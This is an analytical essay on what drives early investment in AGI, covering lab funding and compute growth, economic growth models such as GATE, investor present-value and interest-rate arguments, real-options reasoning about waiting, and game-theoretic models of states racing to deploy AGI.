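# Incentives to Invest Early in AGI: Growth, Finance, Militaries and Recessions

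## How money becomes AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Companies, investors and governments already spend heavily on systems that might lead to it, but researchers disagree about how much closer this spending brings it. It is also unclear what would lead companies, investors, trading firms, militaries and intelligence agencies to invest large sums early, and how much sooner AGI would arrive if they did. A recession or a loss of confidence could instead cut off the funding.

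Definitions of AGI differ slightly. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) required performance at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including novel ones, in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling the technology's dangers. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in the essay Keep the Future Human. OpenAI's definition is more useful to an investor because it measures AGI by work that people already pay for.

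An early AGI system is general enough to do much valuable cognitive work but is still costly, unreliable or incomplete. The strongest systems of late 2026 are at least borderline cases. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent feats that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and the port of a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. Some of these feats took a lot of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, showing that the length of software and research tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months.

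### The chain from money to capability

Investors put money into AGI because they expect a return. Nobody has yet sold an AGI, so they are guessing at the payoff, and their guesses can change a lot even when the technology doesn't. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, thinks the expectation of AGI is likely to bring growing investment in both hardware and software. He also warns that financial markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

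In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger (2025) tracked the capital that frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) had received up to September 2025. OpenAI's total was growing 2.2x a year and Anthropic's 3.5x. Announced funding can take a while to arrive. OpenAI received $10 billion of the $40 billion it announced in March 2025 immediately. The other $30 billion was due by the end of the year, and $20 billion of that depended on the company restructuring.

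A lab spends money on staff and compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The main problem with compute is lead time, the delay between committing the money and being able to use the capacity. Data centres need land, power and chips, and money can speed up only some of that. Hiring staff is quicker than adding compute, but training them is not. Heninger estimated from patchy data that headcount grew about 2x a year at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at Google DeepMind. For OpenAI, press reports after 2023 give figures about half as high as those from market research. Hiring a researcher from a rival adds to a lab's headcount but not to the world's supply of researchers.

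Labs use compute to train new models, to test ideas before a large training run, and to run finished models, which is called inference. Most inference serves customers, but a growing share is used for research inside the labs. Heninger cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that labs should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference. If they do, much of their compute spending goes to running current products. Some experiments also fail, and spending more does not guarantee good ideas.

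The link from training to better systems has the best evidence behind it. Researchers have found scaling laws, which relate a model's size and the amount of its training data to how well it predicts. Korinek notes that labs use them to estimate in advance how much a model will improve with more compute. However, the laws describe predictive accuracy, while customers pay for useful work. Genewein and colleagues leave open how accuracy translates into useful work: if each equal step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, exponentially growing budgets buy only linear progress.

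Better systems should bring in revenue, but only after a delay, because customers need time to reorganise their work around a new tool. Meanwhile, the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues report one estimate of 5x to 10x a year and another that averages 13x. A lab that stops improving its systems therefore loses income quickly, which gives it a reason to keep spending.

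Revenue funds the next round of AI spending and persuades outside investors that the expected return is real. Until revenue covers the spending, the persuasion matters more than the cash. In 2025 OpenAI projected that it would be cash-flow positive by 2029, so its budget would depend for years on investors' expectations.

### Which part of progress money controls

Computing capacity grows when labs spend more on chips, when chips get cheaper, and when algorithms get better. Researchers combine all three into effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, the lab's effective compute triples, although it owns the same chips.

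Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements give 1.5x more compute per dollar each year, that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade, and that algorithms have improved about 3x a year. The product is 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x. Korinek reached the same total two years earlier with a slightly different breakdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the growth in training compute for the largest models but does not separate the effect of price from that of spending.

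| Estimate (growth per year) | Cheaper hardware | More spending | Better algorithms | Effective compute | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5x | 2.5x | 3x | about 10x | 38% |
| Korinek | 1.4x | 2.8x | 2.5x | 10x | 45% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5x with spending | 5x with hardware | 2x to 6x | 10x to 30x | not separable |

The last column shows each factor's share of the growth. Because the factors multiply, each share is the factor's logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total, 11.25. By this measure, the 2.5x annual growth in hardware budgets accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute. If budgets stopped growing, labs could still buy more hardware each year as prices fell. Effective compute would then grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year, and a tenfold gain would take about 18 months instead of 11.

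That probably overstates how much progress would continue with flat budgets. Hardware gets cheaper because chipmakers pay for research, and part of the algorithmic gain also seems to depend on scale. Some techniques save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so a lab gets the larger saving only if it can afford the large run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to such techniques. If we apply that figure to Genewein and colleagues' 3x for algorithmic progress, and credit spending with the scale-dependent gains in proportion to its part in the growth of scale, spending's share rises from 38% to about 65%. This calculation is rough because it combines two sets of estimates, and because measured rates of algorithmic progress vary a great deal with the choice of reference point.

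Researchers also dispute how much algorithms contribute at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances there mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, compared with 7.5 for the algorithmic improvements that all developers share. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, but better technique had its largest effects below the frontier, in smaller and cheaper models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is consistent with this. It uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, to estimate that algorithms make existing abilities about 3x cheaper each year, after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. That rate may be right for the cost of existing abilities but too high for progress towards new ones, in which case money matters more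 for reaching AGI than the table suggests.

AI progress could come to depend less on money if AI systems took over AI research. Tadepalli models that research as a collection of tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output it gives per unit of compute on those tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. For progress to accelerate with no new chips or staff, a doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the supply of automated research labour and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Tadepalli's central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both above the required threshold of one, but the uncertainty ranges for both extend well below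 it. The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The real odds may be lower, since the model omits possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. If the acceleration did begin, the funding that got labs to that point would have mattered a great deal, and later funding would matter less.

### What a buyer adds

A trading firm or an army that pays for an early AGI system can affect AGI development through revenue, direct research funding and competition for scarce inputs. The amounts involved can differ greatly even when the budget is the same.

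A developer can spend revenue on research only after paying the cost of serving the customer. A $100 million contract that takes $60 million in computing to fulfil leaves at most $40 million for the next model, though the sale may also make investors more confident. Direct research funding avoids the cost of serving customers. A hedge fund owns the Chinese lab DeepSeek and had given it $420 million by April 2025, according to a US congressional estimate that Heninger cites.

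A buyer that builds its own AI systems competes with the frontier labs for chips and engineers. If chip factories are already at capacity, its order delays someone else's, and a rich new buyer could even slow frontier progress for a year or two. Later, higher prices should lead to more factories and more trained people, so the buyer's spending could eventually speed progress up.

### Willingness, availability and kinds of downturn

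Willingness to invest depends on what people expect to earn and how much risk they will bear. Availability is whether the cash, credit or share capital exists and can reach the lab. If the trends in Heninger's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI continued to July 2027, the three labs would absorb over 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States. Investors in those funds could still lack the money even if they were entirely convinced about AGI, and the labs would have to look to lenders, sovereign wealth funds or their own customers.

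A general recession is a broad fall in output, employment and spending. It affects AI labs mostly by leading their customers to cut budgets and by reducing the ordinary profits that large technology companies use to pay for data centres. Belief in AGI may be unaffected. A credit squeeze is a period when lenders lend less or charge much more, even to sound borrowers. It directly reduces the money available, but the effect depends on how much a company relies on borrowing. A company that builds data centres with its own cash is barely affected, while a heavily indebted one may have to stop building halfway.

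An AI investment bust is a sharp fall in AI spending caused by disappointed expectations within the sector, for instance when better systems fail to bring the revenue that investors had counted on. It can happen while the rest of the economy is healthy. A bust is harder to reverse than a squeeze because investors still have money but no longer believe in the return, so cheaper credit won't by itself bring them back. Recessions, squeezes and busts can also trigger one another. If AI makes up enough of a country's investment, a bust could cause a recession, and lenders who take losses on half-empty data centres may squeeze credit for everyone else.

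### The older argument that AGI would attract its own funding

In a survey first issued in 2013, Sotala and Yampolskiy derived the incentive to invest in AGI from ordinary automation. Narrow AI often needs major modification or a complete redesign for each new task. An AGI that could learn many jobs without re-engineering would make it much cheaper to replace workers. As narrow systems take over the jobs they can do, jobs that demand adaptability become the bottleneck and make up a growing part of the economy, so the reward for AGI rises. Armed forces had the same motive. In 2000 the US Congress told the military to make one third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy also identified a motive beyond cost, which is that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it.

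Luke Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "a tipping point in development incentives" among eight events that could speed up or slow down AI. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 set off a space race and long-term government funding. Muehlhauser suggested that a similar moment for AI, one that made smarter-than-human machines look inevitable, might start a race between states. He raised a doubt about this in a footnote, since the United States did not pursue extraordinary advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons.

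The same list includes the opposite possibility, that people would recoil as AI grew more powerful. Muehlhauser cites the philosopher David Chalmers for that view. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy a version of the question. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes his account of their answer, that the US government would not try to prevent the creation of AI because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. Shulman (2011) gave a reason to fear this, because during very fast AI progress a small lead in research could become a massive military one.

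*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which the team that finishes first gains so much that every team has reason to skimp on safety. A later RAND analysis weighs the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks and concludes that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) modelled a contest in which every entrant bears its research costs but only the winner collects the prize. They found that only the most competitive teams take part. A bigger prize will not necessarily attract many new investors if most of them expect to lose.

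All of these arguments depend on people believing that AGI is near, which may be mistaken, and none of the early ones estimated how much money would be invested. Investment since then looks more like the gradual pull that Sotala and Yampolskiy described than like the response to Sputnik. Investment in compute grew about 2.5x a year for roughly a decade, and for part of that time, as Korinek notes, the median AI researcher expected AGI in the second half of the century. Much of the early growth must therefore have come from people who wanted better search, advertising and software, and would have paid for them without thinking about AGI.

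## How much growth AGI might bring and what that justifies spending now

Unlike people who paid for better search and advertising, those who invest because of AGI need a view on what it would be worth, and economists' estimates differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, with others who think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. There is little reason to hurry if Acemoglu is right, but today's investment may be far too small if the others are.

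### A model of growth and AI investment

Epoch AI built a model that allows for very fast growth and calculates how much the world should then spend on AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules that form a loop. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which goes back into AI. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, aiming to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

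In the investment module, effective compute costs 1/(H × S) per unit, where H is the computation that a dollar of hardware provides each year and S is the efficiency of the algorithms. Research raises both H and S, but with diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling the research budget makes efficiency improve only about 10% faster. Better software helps every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only new chips. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The module also includes adjustment costs, which make building quickly more expensive. At their default level, adding as much capacity in one year as the world already has costs ten times the ordinary price of the chips.

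The automation module links the largest training run to the share of tasks that AI can do. Once training compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same amount to that share, until AI can do every task. If four tenfold steps separate the threshold from full automation, each step automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by letting a model use more compute on a task. A hundredfold increase in that compute replaces about a tenfold increase in training compute. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person.

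In the output module, people and digital workers perform tasks, and the economy combines those tasks with physical capital. The tasks are complements, so doing far more of one is of limited use without doing more of the others. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily tasks can substitute for each other. It is zero when production needs tasks in fixed proportions and infinite when one task can fully replace another. GATE's default is about 0.6.

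With these settings, the planner spends a huge amount straight away. Potlogea and Ho report an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's post launching the model, *GATE* (2025), put the figure at nearly $20 trillion a year and described it as unrealistic. Most of this spending comes before AI earns much. The planner accepts that because full automation would let AI do the work for which the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year.

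Unlike any investor, the planner knows that full automation is possible and how much compute it takes. It also counts the benefits to everyone, whereas a company counts only its own profit. The model assumes that AI workers can replace people in physical jobs without robots. The planner discounts future well-being by 5% a year, a fairly high rate, so patience doesn't explain the result.

Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the figure down. They first had the planner count only a tenth of the benefit of research, as a company might if its discoveries leaked to rivals, and investment in 2025 barely changed. When they also assumed a 50% chance that automation would stall at 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. They could not identify the main reason for the remaining gap between the model and reality. One likely reason is that their adjustment reduces only the return on research,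 so the planner still counts the full value of running the chips, which no company can expect to collect.

Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts and warns that the numbers are unreliable and that some may come from errors in the optimisation. The direction of the result is more useful than its size. If full automation is achievable and investors can collect enough of the gains, the world probably spends too little on AI, unless faster AI development does enough harm to cancel the benefit.

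### Tools compared with agents

Every task in GATE becomes automatable eventually. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, asked how much growth depends on AI replacing people as opposed to helping them. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never works independently. In "Agent World", AI systems do both kinds of work on their own, and companies can create more of them by buying compute. The equations for output differ in one term:

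Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital, α is capital's share of output, A is technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much work one agent does relative to one person. N grows with investment in compute, so the supply of labour is no longer limited by the number of people. Agents also do research, which raises A.

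Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from set ranges. Some inputs have a good empirical basis, such as capital's share of 0.35 and initial productivity growth of 0.9% a year. The inputs about AI are mostly guesses. Sytsma assumed that an agent does the work of one to ten people, that a unit of compute supports 0.00001 to 0.01 agents, and that society spends 0.3% to 10% of GDP on new compute.

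GDP grew by an average of 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was only 2.6 points, because some runs with explosive growth raised the average. Those runs also raised the average ratio of GDP in 2045, when Agent World's economy was 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A lead of 2.6 points for 20 years would make it about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of the runs, Agent World did worse than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and short of compute.

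The number of agents that a unit of compute supports explained the most variation between runs. Nobody has data on that number, and its range spans a factor of 1,000, so the averages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. Agent World also has a built-in advantage, because an agent is never less productive than a person, while Tool World is always limited by its human population.

Sytsma's 3.8-point gain assumes that developers have already solved safety, alignment and control in Agent World, and that the economy adjusts without social disruption or political backlash. Sytsma estimates that Tool World would still be the better choice if its extra safety and stability were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Sytsma also estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that bringing Agent World forward by a year would be worth about 60% of GDP. That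 gain would go to the whole economy, so an investor would collect only part of it.

### What an investor could justify spending

A rough present-value calculation shows how much the investor's part might be worth. Suppose AI firms eventually collect a share s of the world's annual labour income W as profit, after paying for compute. The profits start after T years and continue for ever. The chance that this happens at all is p, and investors discount future money at a rate d. The spending justified today is:

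p × (s × W / d) / (1 + d)^T

This example sets W at $50 trillion, s at 10%, T at ten years and p at 25%. It sets d at 15%, the required return on AI capital that *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses in its model. Profits of $5 trillion a year are then worth $33.3 trillion when they begin and $8.2 trillion today. Allowing for the 75% chance of getting nothing reduces this to $2.1 trillion. The table shows how that figure changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

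| Input | Starting value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour income captured | 10% | $1.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Chance of success | 25% | $1.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Years until profits begin | 10 | $4.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Discount rate | 15% | $8.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

A given percentage change in the discount rate affects the justified spending more than the same percentage change in any other input, because a higher rate lowers the value of the profits once they begin and then discounts that value further for the wait. But people disagree much more about the other inputs. One investor might put the chance of success at 2% and another at 80%. Competition could also push the share of labour income that AI firms capture close to zero, especially as AI prices are already falling quickly. If the firms kept only 1%, the justified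 spending would be $0.2 trillion.

The result depends less on profits lasting for ever, because at a 15% discount rate about half the value comes from the first five years of profit. The calculation may also count risk twice, since a required return of 15% could already allow for some chance of failure. At 8%, roughly the rate Wachter and Wachter use for the whole stock market, the result is $7.2 trillion.

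The same formula helps explain why GATE produces such large numbers. A planner who counted all $50 trillion, was certain of success and used a 5% rate would arrive at $614 trillion, about 300 times the investor's figure. The comparison is crude because GATE discounts well-being rather than money, but it shows that a planner and an investor can reach very different figures even if they agree about the technology.

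Getting AGI sooner is worth much less than getting it at all. If the profits would arrive in ten years anyway, bringing them forward by one year would be worth 15% of the original $2.1 trillion, or about $0.3 trillion. A single company might pay much more if building AGI first determined who collected the profits.

### The bottleneck objection

These calculations could greatly overstate the gains if a few important tasks prove hard to automate. For example, an economy that automates design but not construction soon has more designs than it can build. Sytsma cites the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that the need for people at some stages of innovation might cap growth even if AI did the rest.

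We can calculate such a cap from GATE's production equation. Suppose AI performs a share f of all tasks in unlimited amounts, people perform the rest, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks, the economy's effective labour can grow by at most a factor of (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)). If none of them can move, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ). The next table applies this to GATE's default elasticity and to the strictest value its users can select.

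| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers can't move | σ = 0.17, workers move | σ = 0.17, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 2.9x | 2.3x | 1.1x |
| 90% | 345x | 35x | 16x | 1.6x |

Both sides can find support in these results. Automating half of all tasks could multiply effective labour nearly sixfold at the default setting, but automating 90% adds only about 60% at the strictest setting, with workers who can't change jobs. The default comes from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the economy as a whole, but nobody has measured how human tasks would combine with almost unlimited AI labour.

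The table gives limits on the size of the economy, but growth also depends on how fast automation happens. Suppose effective labour rises by a factor of 2.5 as the first 30% of tasks are automated, and capital keeps pace. The economy can grow by up to about 20% a year if this takes five years, but by less than 5% a year if it takes 20. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that growth in GATE could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. The speed of automation in their simulations probably explains much of this. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation when they assumed that displaced workers could not move and added investor uncertainty and weaker incentives for research.

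Cunningham's draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* replies more directly. If AI can do everything a person can do, no human task is left to act as a bottleneck, so f in the formula is 1 and the cap disappears. Cunningham therefore reads the papers that predict modest growth as descriptions of a world that hasn't reached AGI.

That reply works because Cunningham defines AGI to include physical tasks done through robots. An AGI that could do nearly all cognitive work but no plumbing or nursing would leave people with a large share of the tasks, and the economy could stay in the middle of the table. Bottlenecks would also reduce the share of income that AI firms could collect, because work that AI does in abundance becomes cheap and more of the money goes to whoever does the scarce tasks.

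Companies might also take decades to adopt AGI. Cunningham answers with an example in which AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its original level, so closing 3.5% of the gap adds more than the economy's entire original output. Regulation would also slow growth, but Cunningham expects the incentive to evade it to become extremely strong. Both answers depend on potential output doubling every year, which physical bottlenecks could prevent.

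### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter instead start with what companies spend and calculate the rise in productivity that would justify it. The five companies they study, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, together invested $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their capital that wears out each year, they owned about $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to invest a total of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

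In their model, a company that becomes b times as productive wants b times as much capital. It has to buy the extra capital and then replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. The value of b that fits the spending is:

b = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

Productivity in the AI sector would thus have to rise about 2.7-fold for the investment to break even. Much of this figure comes from spending that had not yet happened when the paper was written. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so the $1,090 billion for that year is the paper's own estimate. The same method gives about 2.0-fold if we include spending only through the 2026 forecasts, and 1.4-fold if we count only what the companies had spent by the end of 2025.

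The spending data don't show how likely a growth explosion is. For 2028 and 2029, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance each year of another boom of the same size, to express the greatest possible uncertainty. The chance of two more booms, which they call the "singularity", is then 25%. This would add 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 according to their abstract, but about 40 according to their introduction. There is also a 25% chance of no more booms, which would add 5 points. These odds follow from the assumption, so they aren't evidence of what companies or investors believe.

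The estimate for the years after 2030 is based on market prices. The dividend yield on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. A chance of about 4% each year of an AI boom that multiplies dividends by 2.7 would provide that growth on average. This assumes that all expected dividend growth comes from AI booms. If 2 percentage points of it would have happened without AI, the chance falls to about 3%. Counting share buybacks, which also return money to investors, would lower the estimate further.

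Even the 2.7-fold figure reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk of a bubble to that of the late 1990s, when telecoms firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Each company might also invest as if it will win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter calculate the productivity gain implied if each company expects to be the sole survivor, though only one could be right. It ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

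A 2.7-fold gain within one sector is also far short of AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter take to mean 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year. They calculate that reaching it would take roughly three more booms. Companies can therefore justify their current spending without believing in AGI.

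### What interest rates imply

Bond markets provide a test that depends less on the optimism of technology companies. A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, links the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, to expected growth:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher interest rate. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%.

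In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this relationship to argue that markets did not expect AGI soon. People would save less if they expected AGI to bring explosive growth. They would also save less if they expected it to kill everyone, because they would not be alive to spend the money. Either belief should raise long-term real interest rates, but those rates were low. They are still far below what explosive growth would imply. Wachter and Wachter use a real yield of 2.7% for 30-year US government bonds.

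Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but much weaker evidence against a small chance of it. A bondholder who lived through a growth explosion would be so rich that the repayment would hardly matter. In the formula, a 2% yearly chance of an explosion therefore adds at most about two percentage points to the rate, however large the explosion is. Nobody knows ρ and γ precisely enough to detect an addition of that size, and central banks and government borrowing also move rates.

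Uncertainty can also hold the risk-free rate down. People who think AI might make them either rich or unemployed have a reason to keep some savings in safe bonds. Wachter and Wachter calculate that their scenarios would raise the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand on shares would rise by about three points. The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If most of the gains went to a few shareholders, other savers could keep buying bonds at low rates until AGI arrives.

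In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, investors must have lowered their growth forecasts or come to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. We would expect the opposite if each release had convinced them that AGI was closer. However, a release moves prices only if it surprises traders, and even a much better model can disappoint people who expected more. The study also covers few releases, and other economic news affected yields during the same weeks.

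If bond investors are wrong to ignore AGI, their mistake makes AGI cheaper to build. A large technology company with good credit can borrow at rates that include little or no allowance for explosive economic growth, and invest the money in data centres. But the investment could still fail, so shareholders may still want a return closer to 15% than to 2.7%.

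## Whether to invest early or wait

Cheap borrowing makes it easier to build a data centre now, but waiting might still be better. A company that waits a year may learn whether customers will pay for the next generation of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that its money will also buy about 1.5 times as much compute by then. If the company builds now and demand is lower than expected, it can't recover most of the cost. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the gain from delaying an irreversible investment until more is known.

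### The value of waiting

Suppose an investment costs I, and the profits it would bring if made today have a present value of V. The ordinary rule is to invest whenever V is greater than I. An investor who is free to wait should hold out for more:

V* = [β / (β − 1)] × I

V* is the lowest value at which investing beats waiting. β is a number greater than one, and it is the positive solution of this equation:

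½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here σ is the volatility of V, roughly how much V tends to move in a year. r is the risk-free interest rate, and δ is the income the investor gives up each year by waiting, as a share of V. Higher volatility brings β closer to one, which raises the multiple β/(β − 1).

If a data centre costs $10 billion, r and δ are both 5%, and volatility is 40%, then β is about 1.44 and the multiple is 3.3, so the company should wait until the expected profits are worth $33 billion. Building when they are worth $11 billion would make money on average, but by waiting the company can avoid the loss if the value falls and still build if it rises. With volatility of 20%, the threshold drops to $19 billion.

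The threshold for building also drops if waiting is expensive. If customers are already queuing for compute and δ is 15% instead of 5%, the threshold is about $17 billion, even with volatility of 40%.

The formula assumes that investors learn by watching. In AI, they learn much of what they need to know by building, because nobody knows exactly what a larger training run will produce until someone pays for it. A small early investment can be worth making at an expected loss if it shows whether a much bigger one would be profitable. Lead times also weaken the case for waiting, since a company that waits for proof of demand may then wait years for power and chips.

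### What a rival does to the threshold

The formula also assumes that the opportunity will still be there later. If a rival could take the whole prize at any time, at a constant rate of h per year, the last term in the equation for β changes from r to r + h. The table shows the value the company should wait for before investing, as a multiple of the cost, with r and δ still at 5%.

| Volatility of V | No rival | Rival wins at 10% a year | At 20% a year | At 50% a year |
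|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

A rival matters most when the future is very uncertain, because that is when waiting would otherwise be most valuable. In the data centre example, a 20% rate cuts the threshold from $33 billion to about $17 billion. However large h gets, the multiple never falls below one. Fear of losing the prize can therefore explain why a company hurries, but not why it would invest at an expected loss.

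The rival in the table wins at random, but a real rival reacts to what the company does. If two equal companies watch each other, each wants to move just before the other, and both may end up investing as soon as the prize covers the cost. But *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites a model by the economist Helen Weeds in which both rivals hold back if the technology is uncertain enough.

### Breakthroughs and backlashes

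In the standard formula, V changes smoothly, but opinion about AI often changes suddenly. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, built an options model in which changes come only in jumps. A developer spends a fixed amount on research each year and tracks the profit it could earn by launching its current system. Breakthroughs raise that profit at random moments, and backlashes, such as strict new regulation or a failed line of research, lower it. The developer launches when the profit reaches a threshold that includes the same multiple, β/(β − 1).

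In Gries and Naudé's model, a developer that waits keeps paying for research and holds back only the product, so uncertainty can increase spending on AGI while delaying the launch. If backlashes are on average as large and frequent as breakthroughs, the expected time until launch is infinite. More frequent or larger shocks can bring the launch forward or delay it, and they derive an earlier launch only for cases where breakthroughs outweigh backlashes by a large enough margin.

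They conclude that AGI will be too slow and expensive for most private entrepreneurs, so a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba would have to build it. This is more a judgement than a result, because the model contains no estimate of AGI's cost. OpenAI and Anthropic were not governments or very large companies when they started, although both needed far more outside money than most start-ups can raise. The model may also exaggerate delay, because it includes no rival and its launch threshold rises with the amount already spent, which the developer can't recover by waiting.

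### Racing at an expected loss

Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AGI when options theory seems to advise delay. In his model two states can each deploy AGI, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the state that deployed second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

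Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so this loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. It prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π). But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), a threshold that can be far higher.

For example, suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state $20 trillion, and the winner takes everything. Each state will race for any prize above $1.25 trillion, although deployment has a positive expected value only above $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the follower were guaranteed a quarter of the prize, the states would race only for a prize above $2.5 trillion. If they split the prize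 equally, neither would have a reason to be first.

The incentive to deploy gets stronger if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer. In the same example, a state that thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival's a 75% chance, would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of AI labs. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

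The catastrophe term cancels because Tan makes the strong assumption that if a state doesn't deploy now, its rival will, at the same level of risk. If the rival is years away, a state that waits gets time for safety research and the term no longer cancels. Tan accepts this for cases where reliable monitoring shows that the rival isn't ready. Both thresholds also leave out volatility, so Tan never really weighs the option value of waiting against the fear of losing.

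Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimates of D. But a disaster could just as easily lower their estimates of π, the probability that AGI is safe. A fall from 80% to 50% would raise the prize needed to start the race from $1.25 trillion to $2 trillion.

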